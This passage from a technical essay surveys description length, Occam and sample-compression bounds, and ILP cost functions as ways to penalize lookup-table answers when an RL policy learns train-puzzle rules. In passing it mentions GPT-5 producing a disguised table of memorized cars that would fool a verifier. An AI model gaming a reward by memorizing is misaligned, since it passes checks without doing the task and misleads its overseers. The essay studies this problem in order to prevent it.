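The designer still has to choose a restricted language and stick to it. Grünwald insists that the code must not change with the sample size, since otherwise one could choose a new code for each sample that gave a short description to an overfitted hypothesis. Similarly, a designer who picked the language after seeing the puzzle could include a single word meaning "train0, train3, train7 and the other eastbound ones", which would make the table shorter than any rule. If the code is fixed and can describe the true hypothesis, two-part MDL will find that hypothesis given enough data, for many kinds of hypothesis, though the amount of data needed depends on the code.

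Restricting the language also makes it possible to find the shortest description, but some patterns will be missed. The *SLR* prompt for its rule-writing model includes the example rule "More green cars than yellow cars." A language of attributes and values can't express this rule directly, so for a learner limited to that language, the table might well be shorter than a rule even with many trains. ILP systems often use an even simpler measure, such as program size, which Wahlig (2021) weighs against accuracy in *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures*.

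### Paying for predictions instead of hypotheses

Prequential coding, described in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018), transmits labels without describing a hypothesis. Sender and receiver first agree on a learning algorithm, including its starting point and any random choices. The sender transmits the first label using −log2 p bits, where p is the probability the untrained model gives that label. Both then train the model on that example and use the updated model to encode the second label, and so on. The receiver ends up with all the labels and, by repeating the training, the same final model, even though the sender never transmitted it. In practice, people retrain after blocks of examples because retraining after each one would take too long.

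A lookup table saves no bits here, because its entries cover only trains whose labels the receiver already has, and the next label always belongs to a different train. A learner that only stores labels has to treat each new train as a coin toss, so the labels for 100 trains take about 100 bits. A learner that guesses for the first 30 trains, then finds the rule and predicts the other 70 correctly with 99 percent confidence, needs about 31 bits.

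Quinlan and Rivest show, crediting Rissanen, that predicting the labels one at a time can encode them in as many bits as an efficient table. After t labels, s of them eastbound, both people take (s + 1)/(t + 2) as the probability that the next train goes east, without looking at the train itself. The total exactly equals the number of bits needed to state how many trains go east and then which ones. For 100 trains split evenly between east and west, it is 103 bits.

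The choice between these codes can determine whether a neural network counts as shorter than a table. Blier and Ollivier measured the cost of sending the labels of MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. The bare labels take 199,000 bits. A two-part code that writes out each weight of a network in the standard 32-bit format takes more than 8.6 million, even though the network classifies 98.4 percent of new digits correctly. The prequential code took 4,100 bits, with a network that got 99.5 percent of new digits right. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs, it took 45,300 bits, against 166,000 for the bare labels. These networks had learned something much shorter than a table, but the length of a weight-by-weight code doesn't show this.

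*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same code to estimate how complex a trained network is. The estimate, called the regret, is the prequential length minus the number of bits needed to encode the same labels under the final model, which has seen them all. A pure memorizer has a large regret because each label takes many bits when it is new and almost none afterwards. Across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between performance on training images and on new ones. A rival measure, based on how much information the weights hold about the training data, had a correlation of 0.25 or less.

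This is a little less impressive than it sounds, because the prequential length already sums losses on examples the model hadn't yet seen, so the regret is close to being the gap it is supposed to predict. Yang and colleagues also prove that the average regret is at least the description length of the trained weights, but the proof requires a condition that fails under strong memorization, when the weights nearly determine the training labels, as they do when they contain a lookup table.

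For a policy that solves train puzzles, a prequential reward would mean showing it some of the labelled trains, asking for a rule, scoring the rule on the next few, and then revealing their labels and asking again. This amounts to a series of small hidden tests, but unlike testing on fresh cases, it needs no new labels. It does require several responses per puzzle instead of one. It also gives up what made a length penalty attractive, since the reward can no longer be calculated from the text of a single answer.

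It also requires each label to be new to the policy. If training repeats the same puzzles, a policy that has memorized them in its weights can predict the "next" train, and its prequential length will be as short as if it had found the rule.

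## What learning theory guarantees for short hypotheses

If the directions of 100 trains were random, almost certainly no 25-bit rule would fit them all. So a policy that finds such a rule has probably found a real pattern. Learning theory makes this precise by putting an upper bound on how often the rule can be wrong about new trains.

### From one rule to every short rule

Take a rule that someone wrote down before seeing any trains, and suppose it is wrong about a fraction ε of them. If each train is an independent random draw, the chance that the rule gets n trains right in a row is (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). Setting that equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives

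ε = ln(1/δ) / n

This is the simplest case of the test set bound in Langford's (2005) *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*. If the rule gets all n trains right, its error rate is at most ln(1/δ)/n, with confidence 1 − δ. For 100 trains and 95 percent confidence, the bound is 3 percent.

A policy picks its rule after seeing the trains, so the calculation has to cover every rule it could have picked. There are at most 2^L rules of L bits. Each one with an error rate above ε has a chance of at most e^(−εn) of fitting all the trains, and the chance that at least one of them fits is no more than the sum of their separate chances. Adding up chances like this is called a union bound. Setting 2^L × e^(−εn) equal to δ gives the Occam bound:

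ε = (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

The formula also works when the policy can choose a rule of any length, provided that no description in the language is the beginning of another. Each L-bit rule then gets a share of δ equal to δ × 2^(−L), and the shares add up to at most δ. So the limit is tighter for shorter rules, which a length penalty favors.

Here are some limits at 95 percent confidence.

| Hypothesis | Trains it fits | Error rate at most |
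|---|---|---|
| 25-bit rule | 1,000 | 2% |
| 25-bit rule | 100 | 20% |
| 60-bit rule | 100 | 45% |
| 27-bit rule (level 20 of SLR-Bench) | 32 | 68% |
| Table of labels, 96 bits | 100 | 70% |

The last two limits are useless because tossing a coin already gives an error rate of 50 percent. More trains wouldn't make the table's limit useful, because each one adds about a bit to the table's length and L ln 2 / n stays near 0.69. They would lower the rule's limit. A 25-bit rule becomes shorter than the table at 28 trains, but it needs 41 trains for a limit below 50 percent and 407 for a limit of 5 percent. Langford proves that the Occam bound can't be improved without extra information, so a better proof alone wouldn't give a useful limit for the hard tier of SLR-Bench.

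A rule that makes a few mistakes gets a weaker limit, equal to its error rate on the examples plus the square root of (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n). For a 25-bit rule that is wrong about 3 of 100 trains, the limit is 35 percent. Adding the three exceptions gives a 49-bit answer that is right about all 100 trains and has a limit of 37 percent, so adding them earns full reward without improving the guarantee.

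The policy doesn't have to find the shortest rule, which is often too hard. *Occam's razor* (1987), by Anselm Blumer and three colleagues, shows that a fast method of finding a nearly shortest hypothesis that fits the observations is enough for probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, as defined by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. A PAC learner must be likely to end up with a predictor that is nearly always right, using a reasonable number of examples and a reasonable amount of computing time.

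### The rules have to be few

The derivation depends only on there being few short rules, not on their being simple. The statistician Cosma Shalizi makes this point in a note called *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010). He numbers all possible rules and considers only those whose number has the form m^(m^m), where m is a prime no larger than n. Most of these rules are enormously long programs. But for n = 100 there are only 25 of them, so if one fits 100 trains, the union bound limits its error rate to about 6 percent, which is lower than the limit for a 25-bit rule.

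The guarantee comes from committing to a small set of rules before seeing the data. One convenient way to commit is to fix a language and prefer short descriptions in it, but the theorem gives no reason to think that the world favours short rules. Whether the theorem bears on Occam's razor as a principle of science is disputed. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, observe that the original papers and influential textbooks could easily lead a reader to assume that it does, at least when the examples are independent and free of noise.

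The bound can also be used without measuring length. *SYNGUAR* (Wang, Baluta and colleagues, 2021) does this for program synthesizers, which search for a program matching a set of input-output examples. One task was to split a text into its first four words, separated by commas. About 10^42 programs in the synthesizer's language fitted the first example, but only 18 fitted all of the first 12. With 18 candidates, the bound requires 137 further examples, or 149 in total, to be 98 percent confident of an error rate below 5 percent.

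Given two examples, the synthesizer took the first two characters of the text as the first word, because that worked for both. It still overfit with nine. On two sets of benchmark tasks, Wang and colleagues' method found the correct program for 14 of 16 tasks and 53 of 59, using about 200 and 360 examples on average. Without the method, the same synthesizers were given between 2 and 10 examples and found 0 of 16 and 36 of 59. The improvement came from having enough examples for the number of candidate programs, not from a preference for short ones.

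The number of candidate programs depends on the language. Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019), in *Overfitting in Synthesis*, ran five synthesizers on 180 tasks, using six increasingly rich languages for each task. Every synthesizer failed in a richer language on some tasks that it could solve in a poorer one. On one task, the synthesizer LoopInvGen needed 19 rounds of counterexamples when it could only compare numbers, and 88 when it could use all of integer arithmetic. Most of LoopInvGen's measured slowdowns came without extra rounds, so the larger search probably caused them. But the number of rounds also rose in 27 percent of the slowdowns, a sign that the richer language had allowed more wrong programs that fitted the examples.

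The same thing happens to the train rules. If the designer doubles the number of attributes and the number of values, each of the 25-bit rule's five conditions takes 2 more bits. The rule then takes 35 bits, and its error limit with 100 trains rises from 20 to 27 percent. The limit rises even though the rule is the same, because there are now a thousand times as many possible rules with five conditions.

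### Describing a predictor by the examples it needs

Many predictors don't come with a convenient language of rules, but a predictor can also be described briefly by pointing to a few of its training examples. Suppose a learner has to find a rectangle with horizontal and vertical sides from points labelled as inside or outside it. In Floyd and Warmuth's version of this task, the learner saves only the top, bottom, leftmost and rightmost of the points inside. The smallest such rectangle containing those four points labels the whole sample correctly, even if the sample has a million points.

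*Relating Data Compression and Learnability* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1986) introduced sample compression. The learner keeps some of its training examples, called the compression set, and, if needed, a short string of extra information, called the message. A reconstruction function, chosen before the learner sees the data, rebuilds the predictor from the compression set and the message. *Sample Compression Unleashed* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2025) gives the example of a predictor that compares one property with a threshold. One saved example supplies the threshold, and the message specifies which property to compare and in which direction.

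The guarantee comes from the examples that the learner left out. Suppose it keeps k of n examples and there is no message. If someone had chosen the k positions beforehand, the other n − k examples would be a fair test of the rebuilt predictor, and one with an error rate above ε would pass it with a chance of at most e^(−ε(n−k)). The learner chose the positions itself, so the union bound has to cover all C(n, k) ways of choosing them, and all n possible values of k. This gives

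ε = (ln C(n, k) + ln(n/δ)) / (n − k)

With 100 examples and δ = 0.05, a learner that keeps 5 examples has an error limit of 27 percent. The limit rises to 48 percent if it keeps 12 and passes 50 percent if it keeps 13. If it keeps 50, the formula gives 149 percent, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 100 percent. A learner that keeps all 100 has no examples left to test on. A message of b bits adds b ln 2 to the numerator.

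The list of eastbound trains is a sample compression scheme of this kind. Its compression set is the eastbound trains, and its reconstruction function labels every other train westbound. If 50 of 100 trains go east, the list keeps 50 examples, so there is rightly no guarantee. If only 5 go east, it keeps 5 examples and the 27 percent limit applies. That list would be right about 95 percent of the time on new trains because it calls them all westbound, so a low error rate doesn't show that the rule has been found. The list is also about as short as the 25-bit rule, since choosing 5 trains out of 100 takes only 26 bits. A length penalty is therefore much less useful when one label is rare, which makes the equal split in SLR-Bench puzzles more important than it seems.

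Littlestone and Warmuth proved that compression implies learning and asked whether learning also implies compression. Moran and Yehudayoff (2015) showed that it does in *Sample compression schemes for VC classes*. The VC dimension of a class of predictors is the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. It is four for rectangles and infinite for a class that includes every lookup table, because such a class can label any number of cases in every way. Moran and Yehudayoff proved that a class with VC dimension d has a compression scheme whose size is at most exponential in d, however many examples the learner sees. The scheme keeps several small groups of examples, trains a predictor on each group, and takes a majority vote.

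A majority vote among rules may not itself be a rule in the original language. In *Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes*, Chernikov (2026) proves that a scheme of exponential size can always return a member of the original class. He also reports that Cai and colleagues have reduced the size to nearly the square of d for schemes without that requirement, and that the conjecture that a size proportional to d is enough remains open.

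Description length has a similar converse for classes that are closed under exception lists, meaning that a hypothesis with a list of corrections attached still belongs to the class. Board and Pitt showed in 1990 that if such a class is learnable, then a method that finds short hypotheses can learn it. The length of their hypotheses depended on how much confidence the learner wanted. *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail, 2023) removed that dependence. Intuitively, a good learner makes few mistakes on its examples, so a short list can correct them, and the result is a rule with a small lookup table attached.

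### Making a neural network depend on few examples

An ordinary neural network learns a little from every example, so it has no small compression set. Pick-To-Learn, a training method that Paccagnan and colleagues published in 2024, creates one. The method starts with an untrained or pretrained network and an empty compression set. It tests the network on all the data, moves the example with the largest loss into the compression set, and trains the network on that set alone. It repeats these steps until the network correctly classifies every example outside the set.

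Bazinet and colleagues tried this on pairs of handwritten digits and on Amazon reviews that a network had to classify as positive or negative. Their bounds hold with 99 percent confidence.

| Task | Examples kept | Error on new data | General bound | Pick-To-Learn bound | Error after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0.87% | 0.25% | 5.05% | 1.04% | 0.22% |
| 4 or 9 | 2.23% | 0.77% | 10.52% | 2.53% | 0.44% |
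| Amazon reviews | 0.79% | 5.60% | 13.91% | none | 4.19% |

In the first row, the network kept about 92 of 10,597 images, for which the simple formula above gives a limit of 5.1 percent, very close to the general bound. The reviews have no Pick-To-Learn bound because that bound requires the network to make no errors on the examples it left out, and the network trained on reviews still made some.

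The much tighter Pick-To-Learn bound builds on a result in *Compression, Generalization and Learning* (Campi and Garatti, 2023). The result requires that removing examples outside the compression set never changes the set. The rough argument is that if the method would keep k out of n + 1 examples that arrive in random order, the last one is as likely as any other to be kept, so its chance is k/(n + 1). If the network misclassified a new example, Pick-To-Learn would have picked something more had that example been in its data, so the error rate on new examples can't be much higher than k/(n + 1). *Compression, Generalization and Learning* proves that the bound approaches k/n as the number of examples grows.

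For the list of eastbound trains, k/n is one half when the directions are evenly split and 5 percent when 5 of 100 trains are eastbound. Both values equal the table's error rate on new trains. The sharper bound is therefore accurate for a lookup table, while the simple bound is valid but loose.

None of these bounds depends on the size of the network. DistilBERT, which classified the reviews, has 66 million parameters, and a description that listed them all would be far too long. The description can leave out the starting weights because the reconstruction function already contains them, but this is valid only if those weights don't depend on the examples. A language model that had seen the benchmark during pretraining would carry the labels in its starting weights and could get a small compression set without learning anything from that set.

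The method also doesn't always give the tightest guarantee. Bazinet and colleagues trained networks on all ten digits and bounded the cross-entropy loss, which penalizes misplaced confidence as well as errors. Their upper bound was 0.83, compared with 0.011 for a rival method that directly optimizes its own bound.

Applying Pick-To-Learn to a policy that solves train puzzles would require treating each whole puzzle as one example. The guarantee would then cover new puzzles, where answers memorized in the weights are useless.

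### A synthesizer that can return a lookup table

Eusolver, a synthesizer for programs made of nested "if-then-else" statements, is a well-documented case in which a preference for short pieces of code produces a lookup table. It first collects expressions until every example has at least one that gives the right output, then looks for conditions that determine which expression to use for which input. In both stages it tries short candidates before long ones.

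Ji, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *Occam Learning Meets Synthesis Through Unification*, show how this goes wrong. Suppose the right program is x + 1, the examples have the inputs 1 to n, and the language includes the constants 2 to n + 1. Each constant is shorter than x + 1 and gives the right output for one input. Eusolver therefore collects 2, 3, 4 and so on, and has covered all the examples before it ever tries x + 1. The finished program has to look something like this:

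```
if x = 1 then 2
else if x = 2 then 3
else if x = 3 then 4
...
```

Every piece is as short as it could be, but there is one for each example.

Ji and colleagues use a definition from Blumer's paper to rule this out. Leaving aside a factor for confidence, a synthesizer is an Occam solver if the size of its program is at most a constant times s^α × n^β, where s is the size of the right program, n is the number of examples, and β is less than 1. Because β is less than 1, the program grows more slowly than the number of examples, so L/n in the Occam bound shrinks towards zero. The list of constants grows in proportion to n, so Eusolver isn't an Occam solver. A synthesizer that always returns the shortest fitting program is an Occam solver, but one that picks a fitting program at random isn't.

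Their own synthesizer, PolyGen, limits both the number of pieces and their size. Suppose the limit is three expressions. If three expressions can cover all the examples, one of them must cover at least a third. PolyGen draws small random batches of examples and finds the simplest linear expression that fits each batch. Eventually it draws a batch whose examples all belong to one expression, and it is likely to find that expression. It then removes the examples that the expression covers and repeats the process on the rest. If three expressions aren't enough, it raises the limit. The second stage uses one condition for each expression except the last, and keeps the conditions short too.

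In one extreme case, PolyGen needed 10 examples and Eusolver needed 393. The task was to combine results from the two halves of a list to get the largest sum of any run of neighbouring numbers. Among the tasks that both could solve, out of 100, Eusolver needed 2.4 times as many examples as PolyGen when each new example was a counterexample to the solver's latest program, and 1.6 times as many when the examples were random. PolyGen also solved far more tasks, 97 against 67 in the first setting.

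Eusolver's lookup table of constants is a flaw, but a follow-up test by Ji and colleagues suggests that on most of these tasks Eusolver needed more examples mainly because of how it builds conditions. When they replaced PolyGen's first stage with Eusolver's, the number of examples PolyGen needed rose by 15 percent with counterexamples and fell by 4 percent with random examples. When they instead replaced the second stage, which builds the conditions, the number rose by 64 and 31 percent, respectively. They explain that a condition has only two possible outputs, so each example carries less information about it than about an expression that outputs a whole number.

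Two lessons carry over to a compression penalty. First, the penalty has to apply to the whole answer, because a penalty on the average or longest line would leave a table of short lines untouched. Second, the policy doesn't need to find the shortest answer. A third synthesizer, Esolver, always returns the shortest program, but it solved only 9 of the 100 tasks, and on those it needed about as many examples as PolyGen. A policy trained with a length penalty will at best find fairly short rules, and PolyGen's results suggest that those may be good enough. The results don't prove this, since PolyGen's formal guarantee lets the size of its program grow faster than the sixteenth power of the size of the right program, a bound that Ji and colleagues call loose.

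### What carries over to a reward

During training, a reward optimizer tries a huge number of answers and drifts towards whatever scores highest, which usually makes a high score less informative. The Occam bound allows for this search because it covers every rule of a given length at once. A 25-bit rule that fits 100 trains is subject to the same 20 percent limit however hard the optimizer searches. Making the limit hold across 19,000 such puzzles at once, with 95 percent confidence, raises it only to 30 percent.

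The other conditions are harder to meet. Langford calls independence the only unverifiable assumption in his framework, and the guarantees depend on it. The train puzzles nearly satisfy it. Their draws aren't quite independent, because the generator stops when it has enough trains of each direction, but the same limit still holds for new trains split evenly between east and west. Tests for computer programs are much further from independent, because developers write them by hand to exercise particular features, and ten tests of one feature may carry little more information than one. If a program passes 59 such tests, putting n = 59 into the formula would give a number with no clear meaning.

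The guarantee also covers only new cases from the same source. If every red car in the training puzzles happened to be short, a rule about short cars and a rule about red cars might fit equally well. The bound would then apply to both rules, but only on trains from the same generator.

The language must also stay fixed, because the union bound covers only the rules that were short in the original language. A scoring model that keeps learning from the training puzzles while it measures description length breaks this condition.

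The guarantee covers only the object whose length went into the formula. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) showed in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* that a trained neural network can have a much smaller approximation that does almost as well on the training data, and they bounded the approximation's error. They point out that this bound doesn't prove anything about the original network unless the two also agree on new data. Similarly, a bound on a rule that the policy has written limits that rule's errors on new trains from its own puzzle, but not how often the policy will fail to find a good rule for the next puzzle.

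Where fresh cases are available, far fewer examples are needed for the same confidence. By the test set bound, a hypothesis that gets 15 new trains right has an error rate of at most 20 percent. The same limit holds for a 25-bit rule that fits 100 trains from the training data. The test set bound applies to hypotheses of any length, but each new answer from the policy needs its own fresh trains.

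### Long hypotheses that predict well

The bounds guarantee that a short hypothesis that fits many examples has a low error rate. A long hypothesis that fits them may also have a low error rate, but the bounds don't guarantee it.

Nearest-neighbour prediction is the standard example. It stores every training example and gives a new case the label of the most similar stored case. Its description contains the entire training set, so neither the Occam bound nor the simple sample compression bound gives it any guarantee. Yet Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved in 1967 that, with enough examples, its error rate is at most twice the lowest that any method could achieve. Langford also notes that there are stronger results specific to nearest-neighbour methods. A table of trains would do better if it gave each new train the label of the most similar stored train. The list of eastbound trains is useless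 on new trains because it calls them all westbound, not because it is long.

In *The Role of Occam's Razor in Knowledge Discovery* (1999), Pedro Domingos accepted that simple models are worth having because people can understand them. But he rejected the claim that when two models fit the training data equally well, the simpler one will usually predict better. Part of his evidence is that ensembles, which combine many models into a far more complex one, often predict better than any of their members.

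Memorizing can even be necessary for a low error rate. For example, a 25-bit rule might form a language's past tense correctly in 90 percent of cases, with the other 10 percent spread evenly over 100 irregular verbs. A learner that sees 1,000 random cases will meet about 63 of the irregular verbs. Storing those 63 forms along with the rule reduces its error rate from 10 percent to 3.7 percent. If each stored form takes 20 bits, the whole description takes 1,285 bits, and the Occam bound limits its error rate only to 89 percent, which is too high to be useful. The limit for the rule alone is about 20 percent, even though the rule alone makes almost three times as many mistakes.

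Vitaly Feldman proved a general version of this argument in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020). When rare kinds of cases together make up a large share of the data, a learner can't get close to the lowest possible error rate without memorizing the labels of some examples it has seen only once.

A very small penalty is enough to prevent that. If the reward is the share of the 1,000 cases that the policy gets right, storing a verb that appears once adds 0.001 to the reward and 20λ to the penalty. If λ is above 0.00005 per bit, the added penalty exceeds the added reward. At that weight, the penalty on the 25-bit rule is only about a thousandth of the full reward, so a penalty that looks negligible would already remove correct knowledge.

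## Compression scores in inductive logic programming

Learning theory does not settle whether penalizing length helps on real tasks. Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a good source of evidence because its researchers have scored rules by length since the late 1980s and have recently compared that score with others on more than a thousand tasks.

An ILP system starts with background knowledge, positive examples and negative examples. It has to find a set of rules, called a hypothesis, that together with the background knowledge implies every positive example and no negative one. Muggleton and De Raedt (1994), in *Inductive Logic Programming*, illustrate this with a family. The background knowledge includes the facts that Henry is Jane's father and that Jane is the mother of John and Alice. It defines a grandfather as the father of a parent but doesn't define "parent". The positive examples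 are that Henry is the grandfather of John and of Alice. A system can explain both by adding the rule that every mother is a parent.

Muggleton and De Raedt point out that a hypothesis can explain the positive examples in two extreme ways, by making everything positive or by listing the examples. Negative examples rule out the first but can't rule out the list, because it implies nothing beyond the positives. So an ILP system needs some reason other than fit to prefer a rule. It can score hypotheses, for instance by length, or it can use a restricted language that can't express the list. Many systems do both, which makes it hard to tell which one prevents them from choosing the list.

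### Progol and its fallback

Stephen Muggleton's early systems, Duce and Cigol, changed a theory only if the change made it shorter. *Inverse Entailment and Progol* (Muggleton, 1995) defines the compression of a hypothesis as the length of the examples minus the length of the hypothesis that replaces them. A hypothesis that only lists the examples therefore has a compression of zero. If each extra bit halves a hypothesis's prior probability, a hypothesis that explains the examples and is k bits shorter than the list is 2^k times as probable. The 25-bit rule is then 2^71 times as probable as the 96-bit table of 100 trains. This factor depends on the assumed prior, which the examples can't confirm.

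Cigol required every step to compress the theory, which caused trouble with recursive rules. Getting from a list of multiplications to a general rule for multiplying took several steps, and only the last one made the theory shorter. A policy that improves in small steps could get stuck in the same way.

Progol, the successor, scores whole rules. It takes the first positive example and collects everything the background knowledge implies about it, within limits that the user sets. It then searches for a rule built from those facts, with a score of

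p − n − c

where p is the number of positive examples the rule explains, n is the number of negative examples it wrongly covers, and c is the number of literals in its body. A literal is a single statement such as `has_car(T, C)`, and the body is the part after the ":-" sign. During the search, Progol also subtracts an estimate of how many literals the rule still needs. The winning rule must cover no negative examples and have a score above zero. Progol adds it to the theory, removes the examples it explains, and starts again with the next one.

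If no rule has a positive score, Progol prints "no compression" and adds the example itself to the theory, like an entry in a lookup table. In the four-train puzzle from the start, the red-car rule explains two eastbound trains with two body literals and scores 0, so Progol would keep the two facts. If the puzzle had a third eastbound train with a red car, the rule would score 1 and Progol would use it.

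The system was fast even on the hardware of the time. Muggleton reports that it took a tenth of a second to find a single rule for a set of five eastbound and five westbound trains. On a chess task, it took 17 seconds to replace 341 examples of illegal positions with four clauses.

But counting literals is a crude way to measure length. In Progol's score, one positive example offsets one literal, while in the bit counts above, a condition takes about 5 bits and each eastbound train adds only about 2 bits to an efficient table. Progol's score for a rule is therefore too high. A rule with five conditions on one car has six body literals (one of them says that the train has the car), so seven eastbound trains are enough to give it a positive score. With seven trains going each way, the puzzle would have 14 trains, half the 28 needed to break even in bits. If the directions of those 14 trains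 were random, up to 10,000 of the 25-bit rules would be expected to fit.

### What a memorized fact costs in Popper

Popper, an ILP system from 2021, generates a program, tests it on the examples, and uses each failure to rule out other programs. The original version accepted only programs that made no mistakes. As Wahlig observes, such a system must overfit if even one example has the wrong label. In 2024 Céline Hocquette and three colleagues gave Popper a cost function based on MDL:

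cost = false positives + false negatives + number of literals

A false positive is a negative example that the program implies, and a false negative is a positive example that it doesn't imply. The score is a rough two-part code, in which the literals stand for the hypothesis and the errors stand for the list of exceptions. Unlike Progol's score, it counts the head of each rule as a literal, so the fact `eastbound(train0).` adds 1 to the score.

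The table applies this cost to the four-train puzzle, and to a larger one with ten eastbound trains that all have red cars.

| Answer | Errors, literals and cost with 2 eastbound trains | Errors, literals and cost with 10 eastbound trains |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 + 0 = 2 | 10 + 0 = 10 |
| List of eastbound trains | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 + 10 = 10 |
| Red-car rule | 0 + 3 = 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 |

The list of memorized facts always gets the same score as an empty program, because each fact removes one false negative and adds one literal. The disguised table that GPT-5 wrote would score worse. In Popper's format, each car it names would need its own clause with a head and one condition, which adds two literals to remove one error.

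A rule lowers the minimum description length (MDL) cost only if it covers more positive examples than it has literals and false positives combined. Hocquette and Cropper (2026), in *An Empirical Comparison of Cost Functions in Inductive Logic Programming*, give an example in which this criterion goes wrong. In UW-CSE, a database about a university computer science department, Popper found a hypothesis with five literals that covered five positive examples and two negative ones. The literals and false positives add 7 to the MDL cost, while the covered positive examples subtract only 5, so the hypothesis is rejected.

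That rejection looks like a mistake. The task has 64 positive examples and 24,585 negative ones, so a hypothesis whose predictions are right five times out of seven has almost certainly found a real pattern. In an efficient code for the labels, pointing out each positive takes about 10 bits because positives are so rare, and the hypothesis would shorten the encoded labels by nearly 40 bits. If its five literals form one rule, naming the four relations in the body takes about 14 bits, which leaves about 25 to specify how the variables connect. The rule may well save more bits than it takes to state. Popper's cost adds 1 for each missed positive, false alarm and literal, however rare the positives are.

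### Seven scores on a thousand tasks

In older comparisons of scoring functions, a bad result could come from the score or from the search, because ILP systems used to build hypotheses piece by piece with the score as a guide. Hocquette and Cropper avoided this ambiguity by running Popper without a time limit until it found a hypothesis that was provably the best by the score being tested. They did this for seven scores on over 1,000 tasks from 25 domains, including drug design, games, image puzzles and the trains.

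One score counts only errors, and another also uses size to break ties. The MDL cost adds errors and size. The other four put either false positives or false negatives first, with or without size as a tie-breaker.

Counting errors alone gave a mean accuracy of 88 percent on new examples, errors then size gave 87 percent, and MDL gave 83 percent. All three were significantly better than the other four, though Hocquette and Cropper report no test of the three against each other. MDL's performance was uneven across domains. Despite its lower mean, it came first in 10 of the 25 domains, including ties, compared with 7 for errors alone and 15 for errors then size.

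Much of the unevenness came from the number of positive examples. MDL did significantly worse than every other score on tasks with fewer than 10, and it did best on tasks with more than 100. Popper's cost function makes the first result unavoidable, because with five positive examples, no hypothesis of five or more literals can score better than the empty hypothesis. MDL did poorly in a domain of 328 string transformation tasks, each with five positive examples. It also learned nothing on a task about faults in a satellite's power supply, which had fewer than ten positive examples.

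MDL did better on the larger tasks. It had the best accuracy, 71 percent, on a set of drug-design tasks for Alzheimer's disease, and it beat scoring by errors alone on several other noisy datasets with a fair number of both positive and negative examples.

Plain accuracy also overrates a learner that predicts no positives. An empty hypothesis for UW-CSE would be right on 99.7 percent of the training examples, because nearly all are negative. Hocquette and Cropper therefore also report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on positive and negative examples. MDL came last of the seven on that measure. Its positive predictions were usually right, but it missed many positive examples.

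Comparing scores with and without size as a tie-breaker is a cleaner test of whether shorter hypotheses generalize better. Size made a significant difference on synthetic tasks, mostly for the better, but not on real-world ones. The effects were small in most domains. Adding this tie-breaker to the error count raised accuracy by 1 point on Zendo, a game about guessing a secret rule, and lowered it by 4 points on the Alzheimer's tasks. Often the tie-breaker changed nothing, because the longer hypotheses only had extra conditions that didn't affect their predictions.

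Hocquette and Cropper suggest that synthetic tasks favour short hypotheses because the tasks' designers built in simple relationships. The same is true of the train puzzles in SLR-Bench. A length penalty that worked on such tasks might not help a policy trained on messier data.

### Why counting errors was enough

A score based only on errors did surprisingly well. A list of the positive examples makes no training errors, so it gets the best possible score, but its balanced accuracy on new examples would be about 50 percent, the same as for an empty hypothesis. Errors alone and errors then size had the highest balanced accuracy of the seven scores, so Popper can't have been returning such lists on most of the tasks.

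This is probably because Popper couldn't write them. Its user declares which predicates may appear in the head and body of a rule, which determines the hypotheses it can form. Hocquette and Cropper used the same language for all seven scores on each task, but they don't state whether rules could name individual examples.

In two of the domains, UW-CSE and NELL (a database of facts about sports), Popper could not have memorized the positive examples, because its language could not express a rule that covered even one of them without also covering a negative example. Two of the scores minimize false positives first and false negatives second, and the best hypothesis by those scores was the empty one. Any rule that covered one positive example and no negatives would have scored better, as would a list of the positive examples, which has no false positives or false negatives. Popper finds the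 true optimum, so it would have found a better hypothesis than the empty one if its language could express it.

In these domains, the language already excluded tables, so the score didn't need to. The evidence for the other 23 is indirect, but their high balanced accuracy suggests the same. The study is therefore good evidence about whether shorter rules predict better than longer ones, but weak evidence about whether a length penalty keeps out tables. Testing the latter would require a language that allows tables. Hocquette and Cropper leave the effect of changing the language to future work.

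### Banning names

In Progol, one sign in a declaration can make the difference between a rule and a table. The user declares each predicate and marks each argument with a sign. A plus or minus sign means the argument must be a variable, and a hash sign means it must be a constant, such as a colour or a name. Suitable declarations for the trains would be `has_car(+train, -car)` and `car_color(+car, #color)`. These allow a rule to mention red but not any particular car. Replacing `-car` with `#car` would allow `eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, car0_1)`, the kind of clause from which GPT-5 built its disguised table.

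Progol's score would count a memorized fact as compression if the user marked the train in the head with a hash sign, which allows a constant there. The score doesn't count the head, so the bare fact `eastbound(train0).` would explain one example with no body literals and score 1. Without the hash sign, the declarations rule out this fact.

A policy trained with RLVR writes ordinary Prolog without such declarations. The verifier could impose them by rejecting any answer that names a train or a car. This would have much the same effect as the isomorphic check and wouldn't need a penalty weight.

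The ban sometimes excludes the right answer, which can be a fact about an individual. Muggleton and De Raedt imagine an expedition that reports that a creature called Tweety has wings and a beak. An ornithologist who knows that birds have both would conclude that Tweety is a bird. That hypothesis names an individual, and it explains two observations with one fact.

It also works only if names are easy to recognize. In the train puzzles, `train0` is clearly a name and `red` is clearly not, but a number can be either. *Efficient Rule Induction by Ignoring Pointless Rules* (Cropper and Cerna, 2026) gives an example in which the system has to learn a property of whole numbers, and a good rule is that the number is odd, greater than 3 and less than 8. A language that allows this rule also allows "greater than 4 and less than 6", which is a roundabout way to write 5. One such clause for each positive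 example makes a lookup table without naming anything. Programs have the same problem, since a 5 in the code may be a threshold or a memorized input.

In such a language, the score determines whether memorization is penalized. The clause for 5 has a head and two conditions, so it adds 3 to Popper's MDL cost for its literals and subtracts only 1 for the error it removes. A table made of these clauses therefore scores worse than an empty hypothesis. Under a score that counts only errors, the same table is as good as any rule.

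### Errors first, then length

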